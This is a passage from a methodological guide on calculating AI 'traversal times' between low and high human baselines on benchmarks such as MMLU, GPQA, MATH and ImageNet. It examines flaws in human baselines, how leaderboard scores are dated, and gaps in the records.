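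*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) acknowledged that this method probably underestimates people. The human baseline for version 2.0, which added questions with no answer in the passage, used a vote among an average of 4.8 answers per question. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival benchmark, used a different method and measured human F1 on the original SQuAD at 80.7%, about ten points below the 90.5% it quoted as SQuAD's own figure.

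The date when AI passed a human baseline also depends on the metric. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* gives September 2018 for SQuAD 1.1, using F1. But Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang had already reported in June that AI systems had passed the human exact-match score. The 2024 edition of the AI Index gives 2017, so anyone using that date would need to check which score it refers to.

The 2021 edition also reports that AI took 25 months to outperform people on SQuAD 1.1. This is not a traversal time, because the count starts from an AI score of 67.75% in August 2016 rather than from a low human level.

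*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu et al., 2015) asked ten crowd workers to answer each question about an image. An answer gets full credit if at least three workers gave it, and partial credit if one or two did. To compare people with AI fairly, the paper scored AI answers against nine workers at a time, which avoids the problem in SQuAD.

The 83.3% measures how often people choose the same words. "Happy" and "joyful" count as different answers. People scored 95.8% on yes-or-no questions, where wording hardly matters, but only 72.7% on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number. An AI system trained on workers' answers can learn the most popular wording, so it could pass 83.3% without understanding images better than people do.

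**MATH** is a set of school competition problems. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gave 20 random problems from the set to six university students, who had an hour and had to calculate by hand.

| Student | Correct out of 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes mathematics | 8 | 40% |
| Ambivalent about it | 13 | 65% |
| Likes it | 14 | 70% |
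| Likes it | 15 | 75% |
| Qualified several times for the US olympiad | 18 | 90% |
| Won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 18 | 90% |

The 90% baseline is one gold medallist's score, which another student matched. Because the medallist attempted only 20 problems, their score on the full test could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Their only mistakes were small arithmetic errors, so a calculator or more time might have raised the 90% to 100%.

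**MMLU.** Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) based the 89.8% human baseline in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* on the scores of 95th-percentile test takers in the exams that supplied MMLU's questions. On US medical licensing exams, for example, that score is about 87%. Where they had no such figure, they made what they called an "educated guess". One person would be unlikely to score 89.8%, because they would need a top result in medicine, law, physics and dozens of other subjects.

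This makes small differences near 89.8% hard to interpret. OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-4o and 90.8% for o1. If the guesses made the baseline two points too high, GPT-4o had already reached the expert level.

### GPQA and its five human figures

GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions, 198 of which form its Diamond subset. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives three human scores for the full set. Experts who held or were working towards a PhD in the question's field scored 65%, or 74% after adjusting for errors they later identified. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

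The 81.2% in the AI Index is the experts' score on GPQA's Diamond subset, whose questions were selected partly by who had answered them correctly. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes the subset as questions that both experts got right and most non-experts got wrong. Under that rule, the experts would score 100%, so the real rule was probably looser. Selecting questions that experts answered correctly still raises their score.

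OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a press report reposted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Selection could explain much of the gap between 70% and 81.2%, because OpenAI's group had no part in choosing the questions. The two groups may also have differed in skill, effort or time.

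The table shows when AI first reached each figure, using Diamond scores from OpenAI, Stanford HAI and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*.

| Human figure | People and questions | First AI score to reach it | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | Non-experts, full set | GPT-4, 39% | March 2023 or earlier |
| 65% | Experts, full set | o1-preview, 73.3% | September 2024 |
| Just under 70% | OpenAI's experts, Diamond | o1-preview, 73.3% | September 2024 |
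| 74% | Experts after adjustment, full set | o1, 77.3% | September 2024 |
| 81.2% | Expert validators, Diamond | o3, 87.7% | December 2024 |

These are announcement dates. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 but released only o1-preview that day, and it didn't release o3 until April 2025. Using a baseline of 81.2% instead of 70% therefore makes the expert crossing three months later by announcement date and seven months later by release date. The different baselines also explain why OpenAI names o1 as the first model to beat the experts while Stanford HAI names o3, and each is correct for the baseline it uses.

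Whether an AI system reaches the 74% figure also depends on how many attempts it gets. With one attempt per question, o1-preview scored 73.3%. When OpenAI had it answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, it scored 78.3%.

With 34% as L, the traversal time would be at least 18 months for the 70% baseline and at least 21 or 25 months for the 81.2% baseline. But 34% comes from the full set and shouldn't be paired with Diamond scores. Non-experts would probably do worse on Diamond, because it consists of questions that most non-experts had got wrong. Their score could be below the 25% expected from guessing, in which case a program that picked answers at random would already have reached L.

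AI has since come close to a perfect score. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* listed a top score of 95.45% on 1 September 2026, and the company no longer tests new models on this benchmark.

### A review of 115 baselines

These six benchmarks are not unusual. In *Position*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines used to evaluate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI systems. They drew recommendations for designing, running and reporting a human baseline from the literature on measurement and AI evaluation. They then turned these into a checklist and applied it to each of the 115 baselines.

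*Position* concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. Its lay summary adds that most of the comparisons were not very trustworthy. Many tested too few people, or in effect gave people and AI different tasks. The MATH baseline tested too few people, while MMLU's expert figure in effect reflects a different task because it comes from exams rather than the benchmark.

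Wei and colleagues intended the checklist for reviewing old baselines and planning new ones, and they published their data. A researcher tracing a baseline can check that data first, in case it already includes the details.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has two useful requirements for new baselines. If developers summarise human scores with something other than an average or the measure they use for the model, they should justify that choice. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another reference point, such as experts' judgement.

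### When a simple baseline is enough

Careful human testing is expensive. Practitioners interviewed for *More than Marketing?* (2024) valued human evaluation but often named the cost of human annotation as a deterrent. For the SQuAD 2.0 baseline, workers gave an average of 4.8 answers to each of 20,735 questions, at a suggested pace of one answer a minute. That is about 1,660 hours of work, or $17,400 at $10.50 an hour, and experts would cost far more. By comparison, the MATH baseline took six hours in total.

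A rough baseline can still show that AI is well behind humans. Hendrycks and colleagues called their MATH comparison "rough but informative". The best AI system they tested in 2021 scored 6.9%, while the student who disliked mathematics scored 40%. Even a large error in the human score would not have changed the conclusion.

*Human vs. Muppet* (2019) had a similarly limited aim, which was to find the tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, that still had a large gap between people and AI. It gave crowd workers brief training, took five-person votes and presented the result as a conservative estimate, meaning that people could probably do better. An AI system that falls short of such an estimate is almost certainly below the human level, but one that passes it may not have reached that level yet, so a crossing date based on the estimate is probably too early.

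How much this matters depends on the speed of progress:

error in crossing date ≈ error in human baseline ÷ rate of AI progress

AI scores on GPQA Diamond rose from 39% to 77.3% in 18 months, or about 2 points a month. At that rate, a 10-point error in the human baseline shifts the date when AI crosses it by about five months. If scores rose by only 2 points a year, the same error would shift the date by five years. Simple baselines therefore work best for fast-moving benchmarks, provided that the traversal takes much longer than the likely error in that date.

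### Finding a second human level

Even a well-documented baseline gives only one of the two levels needed for a traversal time, and the four databases rarely supply the other. Geometry3K, on Papers with Code, is an exception.

The original papers are more helpful than the databases. For three of the six benchmarks above, the literature gives both a low and a high human figure, but databases usually include only the high one.

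| Benchmark | Possible L | Possible H | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 40% | 90% | One student at the low level, and 20 problems |
| MMLU | 34.5% | 89.8% | L is measured and H is estimated |
| GPQA, full set | 34% | 65% or 74% | Many AI scores are for Diamond only |
| SuperGLUE | None | 89.8% | No second group |
| SQuAD 1.1 | None | 91.2% F1 | No second group |
| VQA | None | 83.3% | No second group |

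MMLU's low figure comes from crowd workers with no special knowledge. When Hendrycks and colleagues published the benchmark in September 2020, GPT-3 had already passed them with 43.9%, while the older GPT-2 had scored 32.4%. AI had passed the estimated expert level of 89.8% by September 2024 at the latest, when OpenAI reported 90.8% for o1 and 92.3% for o1-preview. The traversal therefore took at most a little over four years, if that estimate is about right.

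AI scored far below 40% on MATH in March 2021, and OpenAI reported 94.8% for o1 in September 2024. The traversal from the weakest student to the gold medallist therefore took less than three and a half years. The weakest student was a computer science PhD student, so a traversal starting from the general public's level could have taken longer.

Some figures can be mistaken for low human levels. Agrawal and colleagues found that people scored 40.8% on VQA without seeing the images, which reflects missing information rather than low skill. They also estimated that their best AI system performed as well as a child aged 4.74, but they tested no children and relied on crowd workers' guesses about how old a person would need to be to answer each question.

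If the original paper has only one level, the next step is to look for another study that tested different people on the same questions, as OpenAI did with GPQA Diamond. Some newer benchmarks include results for several groups of people. *Soohak* (2026), a test of research-level mathematics, has separate teams of undergraduates with olympiad experience, olympiad medallists and researchers with PhDs. These are team results, though, not individual ones, and the denominators need checking. The team with two olympiad gold medallists solved 25 of the 44 problems it attempted, which isn't the same as scoring 57% on the whole test.

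Failing that, a researcher can test a low-skilled group directly, as AI Impacts did for ImageNet. The new group should have the same time limit, tools and scoring rule as the group behind H. A random sample of questions is enough, but 20 is too few for most purposes. If people's true score is 60%, the standard error is 11 points with 20 questions and 5 points with 100.

When no test is possible, the record may still give an upper limit on the traversal time. If the best AI score on some date was clearly below anything an untrained person would get, the traversal started after that date, so the time from that date until AI reached H is longer than the traversal time. If the record starts too late to include such a score, the researcher should report the crossing date for H and leave the traversal time blank.

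## Rebuilding and dating the record history

With two human levels in hand, a researcher still needs a record history that starts below the lower one. None of the four databases supplies one that can go straight into the calculation. Building it takes five steps:

1. Collect every score on the benchmark in one metric, from every source that has them.
2. Set aside scores that systems got under different conditions.
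3. Date the remaining scores by a single rule.
4. Sort them by date and keep each score that beats all earlier ones.
5. Read off the first score that reaches L and the first that reaches H.

A short script can do the last two steps. Most mistakes come from the first three.

### Collecting scores in one metric

Scores reported under the same metric name can be on different scales. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better, but testing programs calculate it differently. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compares a program that averages the model's error over tokens with one that averages it over words. For Meta's Llama-2-7B, the first gives 5.47 and the second 8.79, although the model's predictions are the same. A record history that mixed the two would show a change in performance when only the calculation had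 changed.

A database can also be wrong about whether higher or lower scores are better on a metric. In the Papers with Code data, Ott and colleagues found 662 metrics with a consistent direction and 87 for which higher scores seemed to be better on some benchmarks and lower scores on others. If a script sorts one of those 87 the wrong way, it will list the worst system as the record holder.

One benchmark's scores may also be spread across several leaderboards. Papers With Code 2's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding* lists three for MMLU, under multi-task learning, question answering and transfer learning, and separate ones for "MMLU (5-shot)" and for individual subjects. "5-shot" means the prompt includes five sample questions with their answers.

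### Setting aside scores from other conditions

The table shows how much a single model's MMLU score can vary with test conditions. The model is LLaMA 65B, which Meta released in February 2023. Two scores come from Batzner and colleagues and two from OpenCodePapers' *multi task language understanding on mmlu*, a surviving copy of the old leaderboard.

| Score | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|
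| 48.8% | One testing program | Batzner and colleagues |
| 63.4% | 5-shot | OpenCodePapers |
| 63.7% | Another testing program | Batzner and colleagues |
| 68.9% | After further training (fine-tuning) | OpenCodePapers |

The gap between the lowest and highest is 20 points, which is more than a third of the distance between MMLU's two human levels.

Extra training data is another common difference. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* handled this well on its ImageNet graph by plotting three systems with extra training data separately from the rest. It also used validation-set scores throughout. Mixing validation and test scores would have been a mistake, because developers can tune a system on a validation set, and its scores there tend to be higher.

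Ensembles need similar care. An ensemble combines the answers of several systems, as a majority vote combines the answers of several people, and it usually scores higher than its members do alone. Comparing its score with a panel's is fairer than comparing it with one person's.

Sorting scores into separate records is better than deleting them because the researcher can then see whether the choice of scores matters, as it does a great deal on MMLU. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) names Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, as the first model to pass the expert baseline of 89.8%, with a score of 90.0%. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticizes Google for comparing this score with a 5-shot score for GPT-4, because Gemini Ultra used a more elaborate method called chain of thought with uncertainty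 routing. In that method, the model writes out its reasoning many times and uses the most common answer if enough of the answers agree. OpenCodePapers lists Gemini Ultra's 5-shot score as 83.7%, about six points below the baseline.

A record limited to 5-shot scores does not cross the expert baseline in 2023. That limit is probably too strict, since people also reason before they answer. Allowing voting over many attempts is harder to defend if H stands for one person. A rule that allows reasoning but not voting puts the crossing between December 2023 and September 2024, when OpenAI's o1 models scored above 90%.

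Even under Google's method, the score barely exceeded the human baseline. In the AI Index graph it is 90.04%, 0.24 points above the baseline, and the standard error of such a score on MMLU's 14,079 test questions is about 0.25 points.

For AI agents, the conditions include the software around the model. Batzner and colleagues looked at results on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the findings of published research. Using Claude Code instead of another agent program raised accuracy substantially for one version of Claude Opus and lowered it for another, so adding a fixed number of points can't correct for the software.

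### Choosing one dating rule

A score can have several dates: when the developer released the model, when somebody ran the test, when the result first appeared in public, and when a later paper repeated it. The four databases differ in which date they use.

| Source | Date on a score | Possible error in one crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| EFF notebook | First version of the paper with the result, in principle | Up to six months either way for entries dated 1 July; some months late where a conference date replaced a preprint's |
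| Papers with Code | Date of the linked paper | Two years late, or a year and a half early, in the MMLU examples below |
| Stanford AI Index | Calendar year | Up to six months either way if the reader assumes mid-year, plus any error in the source of the score |
| Epoch AI | Release of the model | Four months late for o3, which OpenAI announced before release; early by any amount if testers added something newer to the model |

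Papers with Code's rule can produce the largest errors because it depends on which paper a contributor linked. OpenCodePapers dates GPT-3's 5-shot score of 39.7% to 20 October 2022 because the entry links to a paper from that day about other models. Hendrycks and colleagues had published a GPT-3 score of 43.9% in September 2020, 25 months earlier.

If a positive error means that a date is too late, then

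error in traversal time = error in t(H) − error in t(L)

A delay that affects both crossings equally therefore cancels out, so the traversal time is still correct if every date in a record is four months late. Taking the lower crossing from one database and the upper crossing from another introduces an error, because the two delays then differ. It is safer to apply one mediocre dating rule throughout than to use the best available date for each score.

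The better rule depends on the kind of system. Researchers in the 2010s often built a system for one benchmark and published its score in the same paper, so the date of the paper's first version works well. For a general model that outsiders tested later, the release date better indicates when AI could do the task, provided they tested the model as released. A researcher who combines both periods should calculate the traversal time under each rule and report any difference.

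Comparing each system's name with its date can also reveal errors. OpenCodePapers lists a system called "chatgpt/gpt3.5(20B)" with 67.5% on 29 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. The score and date are right, but they belong to Chinchilla, the DeepMind model introduced in the linked paper. Hendrycks and colleagues list the same score for Chinchilla on their own results page.

A score of 73.5% for "llama 2(65b)" probably has the same fault. Its date is 20 October 2022, but Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. Moving the score to 2023 to match the name would have introduced a nine-month error.

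### The MMLU score from before MMLU

The 2024 edition of the AI Index reports that the best MMLU score had risen by 57.6 percentage points "since MMLU's inception in 2019", to 90.0%. That implies a score of 32.4% in 2019. But Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU in September 2020, on the 7th according to Papers With Code 2. The graph beside the AI Index's sentence also starts in 2019, so the year is not just a slip in the wording.

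In Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, only GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, has an overall score of 32.4%. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which introduced GPT-2, came out on 14 February 2019. The AI Index credits its graph to Papers with Code, where a score's only date was that of the linked paper. Somebody probably linked GPT-2's score to GPT-2's own paper, which moved the score's date back by almost nineteen months.

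This explanation can be tested against the other models in the same paper. The AI Index plots each year's best score, so if model papers supplied the dates, GPT-2 should have the highest score of any model from 2019.

| Model | Score in the MMLU paper | Year of the model's own paper |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 27.1% | 2019 |
| RoBERTa | 27.9% | 2019 |
| GPT-2 | 32.4% | 2019 |
| GPT-3, largest version | 43.9% | 2020 |
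| UnifiedQA | 48.9% | 2020 |

If the date came from the MMLU paper instead, all five scores would fall in 2020 and the graph would begin at 48.9%.

A second series has the same early start. Our World in Data's *Performance on knowledge tests (MMLU)* (2024) republishes an Epoch AI dataset that covers 2019 to 2023 and includes "GPT-2 (finetuned)". Every other model listed came out in 2020 or later, so GPT-2 must be the 2019 entry.

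The paper that the original leaderboard linked to for the 32.4% score is still inferred, because OpenCodePapers does not list that score. The place to check is the archived evaluation tables on Hugging Face.

The 32.4% score should not be dated by GPT-2's release in 2019, because the model released that year did not get that score. Hendrycks and colleagues first trained it further on the question sets behind UnifiedQA, a 2020 system, and on about 1,800 of MMLU's own questions, so nobody could have built the tested version in 2019. Epoch AI dates its own test results by model release, but this works only for a model that testers leave unchanged.

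The error has little effect on a traversal time that starts from MMLU's low human level of 34.5%, because GPT-2 scored below that level and the first models above it date from 2020 under either rule. If the low level had been 30%, the error would have moved the crossing from September 2020 to February 2019. The error also changes the rate of progress. On the AI Index's dates, scores rose by 57.6 points in about four years, or 14 points a year. From UnifiedQA's 48.9% in September 2020 to Gemini Ultra's 90.0% in December 2023, they rose by under 13 points a year.

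### How much of the record is missing

Cleaning and dating can't restore scores that nobody entered, and many may be missing even for a famous benchmark. In the OpenCodePapers list for MMLU, the oldest score of 87% or less is dated 29 March 2022, when the record was already 67.5%. The list has none of the five scores from the MMLU paper. It also lacks the best score of 2022, which was 75.2% according to the AI Index, so anyone who relied on this copy could not date the lower crossing.

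Ott and colleagues measured the gaps on a larger scale. About half of their 3,765 benchmarks had too few dated results to show a trend, both in language processing (50%) and in computer vision (48%). Only 654 benchmarks, or 17%, had a record of at least five entries over at least a year. Those are the realistic candidates for a traversal time, though they would also need two human levels.

Research is also concentrated on a few datasets. The most popular 10% of datasets in language processing, and 5% in computer vision, appeared in as many papers as all the others in their field combined. Traversal times calculated from this data will therefore describe the tasks researchers found most interesting, which may not be typical.

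To estimate how many records Papers with Code had missed, Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random. They found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited these datasets. They read a random 365 of the citing papers, and 14 of those (3.8%) reported a new state of the art. At that rate, the whole set would contain about 291 such papers. Papers with Code had 95, about a third.

The estimate of one-third coverage is rough. Ott and colleagues chose the sample size to give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which is larger than the 3.8% they measured. Because they found only 14 papers, the true coverage could plausibly be between 20% and 54%. Their description also doesn't make clear whether the 14 include papers already on the site. If the 14 exclude those papers, the estimate falls to about a quarter.

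If coverage is a third and inclusion is random, the chance that a database holds both of the results that set the true crossing dates is about one in nine. The effect on the dates is usually smaller than this suggests, since another system may have passed the same level weeks later. Ott and colleagues also cite an analysis which found that the omitted papers mostly had few citations. That analysis found some bias towards recent work too, which is more worrying for traversal times because sparse early records make the lower crossing look too late and the traversal too short.

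According to Ott and colleagues, a study by Martínez-Plumed and others found that long-running collaborations between universities and large technology companies dominated the state of the art on 25 popular benchmarks. Because the study covered popular benchmarks, it can't show how complete the record is elsewhere. It does suggest looking for missing scores in the papers of the groups that held the records just before and after a crossing.

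Kathrin Blagec, who prepared the data for Ott and colleagues, has also studied AI performance metrics, which Ott and colleagues describe as enormously varied and often of questionable quality. A traversal time calculated from a poor metric is unreliable even if the record is complete.

Filling the gaps by hand is slow, because only about one in 26 citing papers in Ott and colleagues' sample had set a record. But a researcher only needs to search around the two crossings, working backwards from each recorded date. Ott and colleagues have also published files that contain only the record-setting results for each benchmark, after checking whether higher or lower scores are better on each metric. These files run to mid-2021 and can be used to check a record history rebuilt by hand.

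### When agreement is not confirmation

When two databases list the same score and date, often one has copied the other or both have copied a third, so the match doesn't necessarily confirm the record.

| Where the figure appears | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| EFF notebook | Earlier collections, and research papers |
| Papers with Code | EFF notebook, other collections, official leaderboards, papers and volunteers |
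| AI Index 2019, ImageNet | Papers with Code |
| AI Index 2024, MMLU, HumanEval and TruthfulQA | Papers with Code |
| Our World in Data, ImageNet | Papers with Code |
| Our World in Data, MMLU | Epoch AI |
| AI Index 2026, GPQA Diamond, OSWorld and FrontierMath | Epoch AI |

Our World in Data's *ImageNet* (2024) describes its series as Papers with Code data "with major processing". So three public graphs of ImageNet progress could depend on a single leaderboard entry, which could have come from EFF's notebook or one of the collections the notebook drew on.

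The GPT-2 score in both graphs almost certainly comes from one table in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, although one graph took it from Papers with Code and the other from Epoch AI, which gathered their data separately. Both graphs put the score in 2019, but this shows only that both series dated it by the model, not that they confirmed it independently. Shared mistakes are among the best signs of a common source, because two teams that measure the same thing separately rarely make the same error.

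Copying is common partly because testing is expensive. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating the test runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Confirming a recorded score requires running the test again. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's project for testing language models under common conditions, and compared the results with the official records answer by answer. On one reasoning test, the official records for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, which scored zero. In the rerun, the same model gave real answers and scored low, but above zero. On another test, the two runs had used different questions because the order of the data had changed. Comparing the official scores with a second database that had copied them would have revealed neither problem.

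### Recording the conditions from the start

*Every Eval Ever* is meant to make this kind of reconstruction unnecessary. Batzner and colleagues designed a standard format for AI test results, with feedback from about 150 researchers and practitioners, and opened a shared collection on Hugging Face. By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Programs convert results from three common testing tools into the format, and contributors have added converters for leaderboards.

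Several of the fields address problems that the older databases left to the user.

| Problem in older records | What the new format records |
|---|---|
| Unclear whether higher or lower is better | The direction and range of each metric |
| Unclear who ran the test | Whether it was the developer, an outside group or the contributor |
| Copied scores look like fresh tests | Whether the result came from a document or from a test run |
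| Unknown settings | Temperature, number of samples and similar settings |
| One date with an unclear meaning | When the test ran, and separately when somebody created the record |

The format also keeps conflicting results side by side. LLaMA 65B's two scores, which come from different testing programs, are both valid records, and a reader can see from the attached details why they differ. Nobody can alter a record once the project has accepted it. Corrections are added separately, so old calculations stay reproducible.

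The fields can only be as complete and accurate as the original reports. More than 98% of the results don't identify the service that ran the model. Batzner and colleagues also found that, on average, only 23% of results gave the temperature, counting each of their 31 source formats equally. They accepted incomplete records because a strict standard would have excluded most existing results.

Every entry must include the date it was created, but the date of the test is optional. A script that sorts by creation date would put a result from a 2020 test in the year somebody uploaded it.

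The collection also has little coverage of early AI. Among the 25 systems that appear most often, the oldest is GPT-3.5, from 2022. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website built around research preprints. Researchers who need the earliest scores in a record history from the 2010s will still have to use the Papers with Code archive.

The data also still needs some cleaning. "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" appear as two different models, each with about 600 results. The list of models includes "Human", in thirteenth place with 545 results, the same problem as on Papers with Code.

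## A worked example: ImageNet image classification

ImageNet is one of the few benchmarks with both a long record of AI scores and scores from humans at more than one level of skill. Its organisers ran a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017. The main task was to match each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. A system could make five guesses per image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

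AI Impacts calculated in 2020 that AI took three years to get from untrained to trained human level on this task. Some changes to the inputs don't affect the result, but replacing one person's score with another's can change it to one year or five.

### AI Impacts' calculation

Nobody had published a score for untrained people, so AI Impacts measured the low level itself. Five people, drawn from its team and their friends, took the test on a web page built by Andrej Karpathy, a Stanford researcher. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81% (a 19% error rate). They were not a random sample and had no time limit. AI Impacts doesn't say how many images each person labelled, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

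The high level comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), written by the contest's organisers. They tested two people, whom they called expert annotators. The better one, Karpathy, practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% of them wrong.

The screen showed a list of all 1,000 categories with 13 example photographs of each. The annotators averaged about one image a minute, so 1,500 images would take about 25 hours. Confusions between similar animals, such as breeds of dog, made up 37% of Karpathy's errors. Another 24% happened because he didn't think of the right category.

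Even a perfect observer would not score 100%. Karpathy (2014) explained in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* that the organisers collected pictures by searching for a category name and asking people a yes-or-no question, such as whether the picture showed a Border Terrier. Nobody had to choose between 1,000 categories, so some pictures have the wrong label, and others show several things from the list but only one counts as the correct answer.

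With L at 19% error and H at 5.1%, AI Impacts looked for the first AI scores to reach each level. AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, reached L in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%. ResNet, from Microsoft, reached H in 2015 with 4.49%, so the traversal time is three years.

AI Impacts took both AI scores from the systems' own papers. It used Papers with Code only to show that accuracy kept improving between 2015 and 2020, which has no effect on the traversal time. So none of the four databases supplied a number for the calculation.

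### The contest record

The table gives each year's winning top-5 error on the test set and the human level that the winner was first to reach. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and leave out systems that used extra training data. ImageNet's *ILSVRC2017 overview* (2017) also gives the winning errors for later years, rounded.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Human level newly reached |
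|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | None |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | Worst volunteer (26%) |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | Median volunteer (19%) |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Second annotator (12.0%) |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | Best volunteer (11%) |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | Karpathy (5.1%) |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | None |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | Both annotators combined (2.4%) |

The second annotator practised on only 100 images and then labelled 258. Almost half of this person's errors came from overlooking the right category. The annotator, described as an expert in one source, had an error rate of 12.0%, slightly worse than the 11% of AI Impacts' best volunteer, who is described as a beginner in another source.

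The combined figure comes from the 204 images that both annotators labelled. Russakovsky and colleagues counted an image as correct if either person got it right. This effectively gives people ten guesses per image, while AI systems get five, so 2.4% is too demanding a target for AI.

The 2011 entry is the weakest in the table. XRCE was only 0.2 points better than the worst volunteer, whose score AI Impacts gives to the nearest whole percentage. The organisers also changed some of the 1,000 categories after both the 2010 and 2011 contests. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the results comparable because the size of the dataset stayed the same, but a 0.2-point difference is too small to rely on when the categories differ.

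### Ellis's figures for the same benchmark

Asher Ellis, in *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, used the same 5.1% and the same contest but got different times.

| | AI Impacts | Ellis |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner level | 19% error, measured | About 10% error, twice 5.1% |
| Name for the 5.1% level | Trained human, or superhuman | Average human |
| Superhuman level | 5.1% error | About 2.5% error, half of 5.1% |
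| First attempt to beginner | Before 1998 to 2012, over 14 years | 2010 to 2013, 3 years |
| Beginner to 5.1% | 2012 to 2015, 3 years | 2013 to 2015, 2 years |
| 5.1% to half that error | Not calculated | 2015 to 2017, 2 years |

Most of the disagreement is about what 5.1% represents. Ellis treats it as average human performance and derives the other two levels by doubling and halving it. But Karpathy had practised on hundreds of images, and AI Impacts' five untrained volunteers each made more than twice as many errors, so they all did worse than Ellis's beginner level of 10.2%. The label "average" therefore doesn't fit, and the two-year "beginner to average" time describes progress between two fairly skilled levels.

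The gap in the first-attempt row is long because Ellis starts counting with the first ImageNet contest in 2010, while AI Impacts counts image classification in general and goes back to LeNet, a 1998 network for recognising images.

Ellis's dates also depend on the word "around". Twice 5.1% is 10.2%, but the 2013 winner's error rate was 11.7%. If the beginner level is exactly 10.2%, AI reached it in 2014, and the time from beginner to average shrinks from two years to one. Half of 5.1% is 2.55%, which SENet did reach in 2017.

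The two ranges are nearly the same width when measured as ratios. AI Impacts' range goes from 19% to 5.1% error, a factor of 3.7, and Ellis's goes from 10.2% to 2.55%, a factor of 4. Between 2010 and 2017, the winning error halved about every 23 months. At that rate, crossing AI Impacts' range would take 3.6 years and crossing Ellis's would take 3.8. So Ellis's four years from beginner to superhuman look similar to AI Impacts' three, but they cover a later part of the same record, when the systems were more skilled.

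### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes one of AI Impacts' choices and keeps the others. The times are differences between calendar years, as in the original calculation.

| Choice | L reached | H reached | Traversal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' own choices | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
| L is the worst volunteer | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| L is the best volunteer | 2014 | 2015 | 1 year |
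| H is the second annotator | 2012 | 2013 | 1 year |
| H is both annotators combined | 2012 | 2017 | 5 years |
| AlexNet's error is 16.4%, not 15.3% | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
| Test error instead of validation error for H | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
| Ensemble instead of single model for H | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
| Top-1 instead of top-5 | No human score | No human score | Can't be calculated |

Changing two human levels together widens the spread further. The traversal time is six years from the worst volunteer to the combined annotators. It is minus one year from the best volunteer to the second annotator, because the "high" level is then easier to reach than the "low" one.

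The technical choices about AI scores matter much less. AlexNet's 15.3% error rate came from an entry trained with additional ImageNet pictures, and its entry without them had an error rate of 16.4%. The 16.4% figure is better for a record limited to the contest's own training data. Both are well below the median volunteer's 19%.

The crossing years are stable here because AI improved in large jumps. The winning error fell from 25.8% to 16.4% in 2012, so any error rate between those two figures for the low human level gives 2012 as the crossing year. The median volunteer's accuracy could have been anywhere from 75% to 83% without changing that year. At the top of the human range, any error rate from 3.57% to just under 6.7% gives 2015.

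That second interval is wide enough to cover the sampling error in Karpathy's score. With 1,500 images, an observed 5.1% means his error rate on the whole test set could plausibly be anywhere from 4.1% to 6.3%, and all of those values fall between GoogLeNet's score and ResNet's. The second annotator's score is less certain. An observed 12.0% on 258 images could mean an error rate anywhere from about 9% to 16%, so the crossing could be in 2013 or 2014.

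The human baseline is also uncertain because it depends on how much effort Karpathy put in. In a 2015 update, Karpathy (2014) described human accuracy as a trade-off between effort and error, with a lower limit of about 2% error, and guessed that avoiding careless mistakes would have brought the error rate to about 3%. With a 3% baseline, AI would have caught up around 2016, for a traversal time of four years. No contest winner reached a 2% error rate.

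### Which month in 2015

The three-year figure depends on which result counts as the upper crossing. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015) reported a test error of 4.94% and described it as the first result to surpass the human error of 5.1%. That score came from combining several models. The best single model had an error of 5.71%, still above Karpathy's 5.1%.

The same team later built ResNet. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* reports 3.57% on the test set for an ensemble, and AI Impacts' figure of 4.49% is for a single ResNet on the validation set. ImageNet (2015) announced the contest results on 10 December. The crossing therefore falls in February if ensembles count and in December if only single models do.

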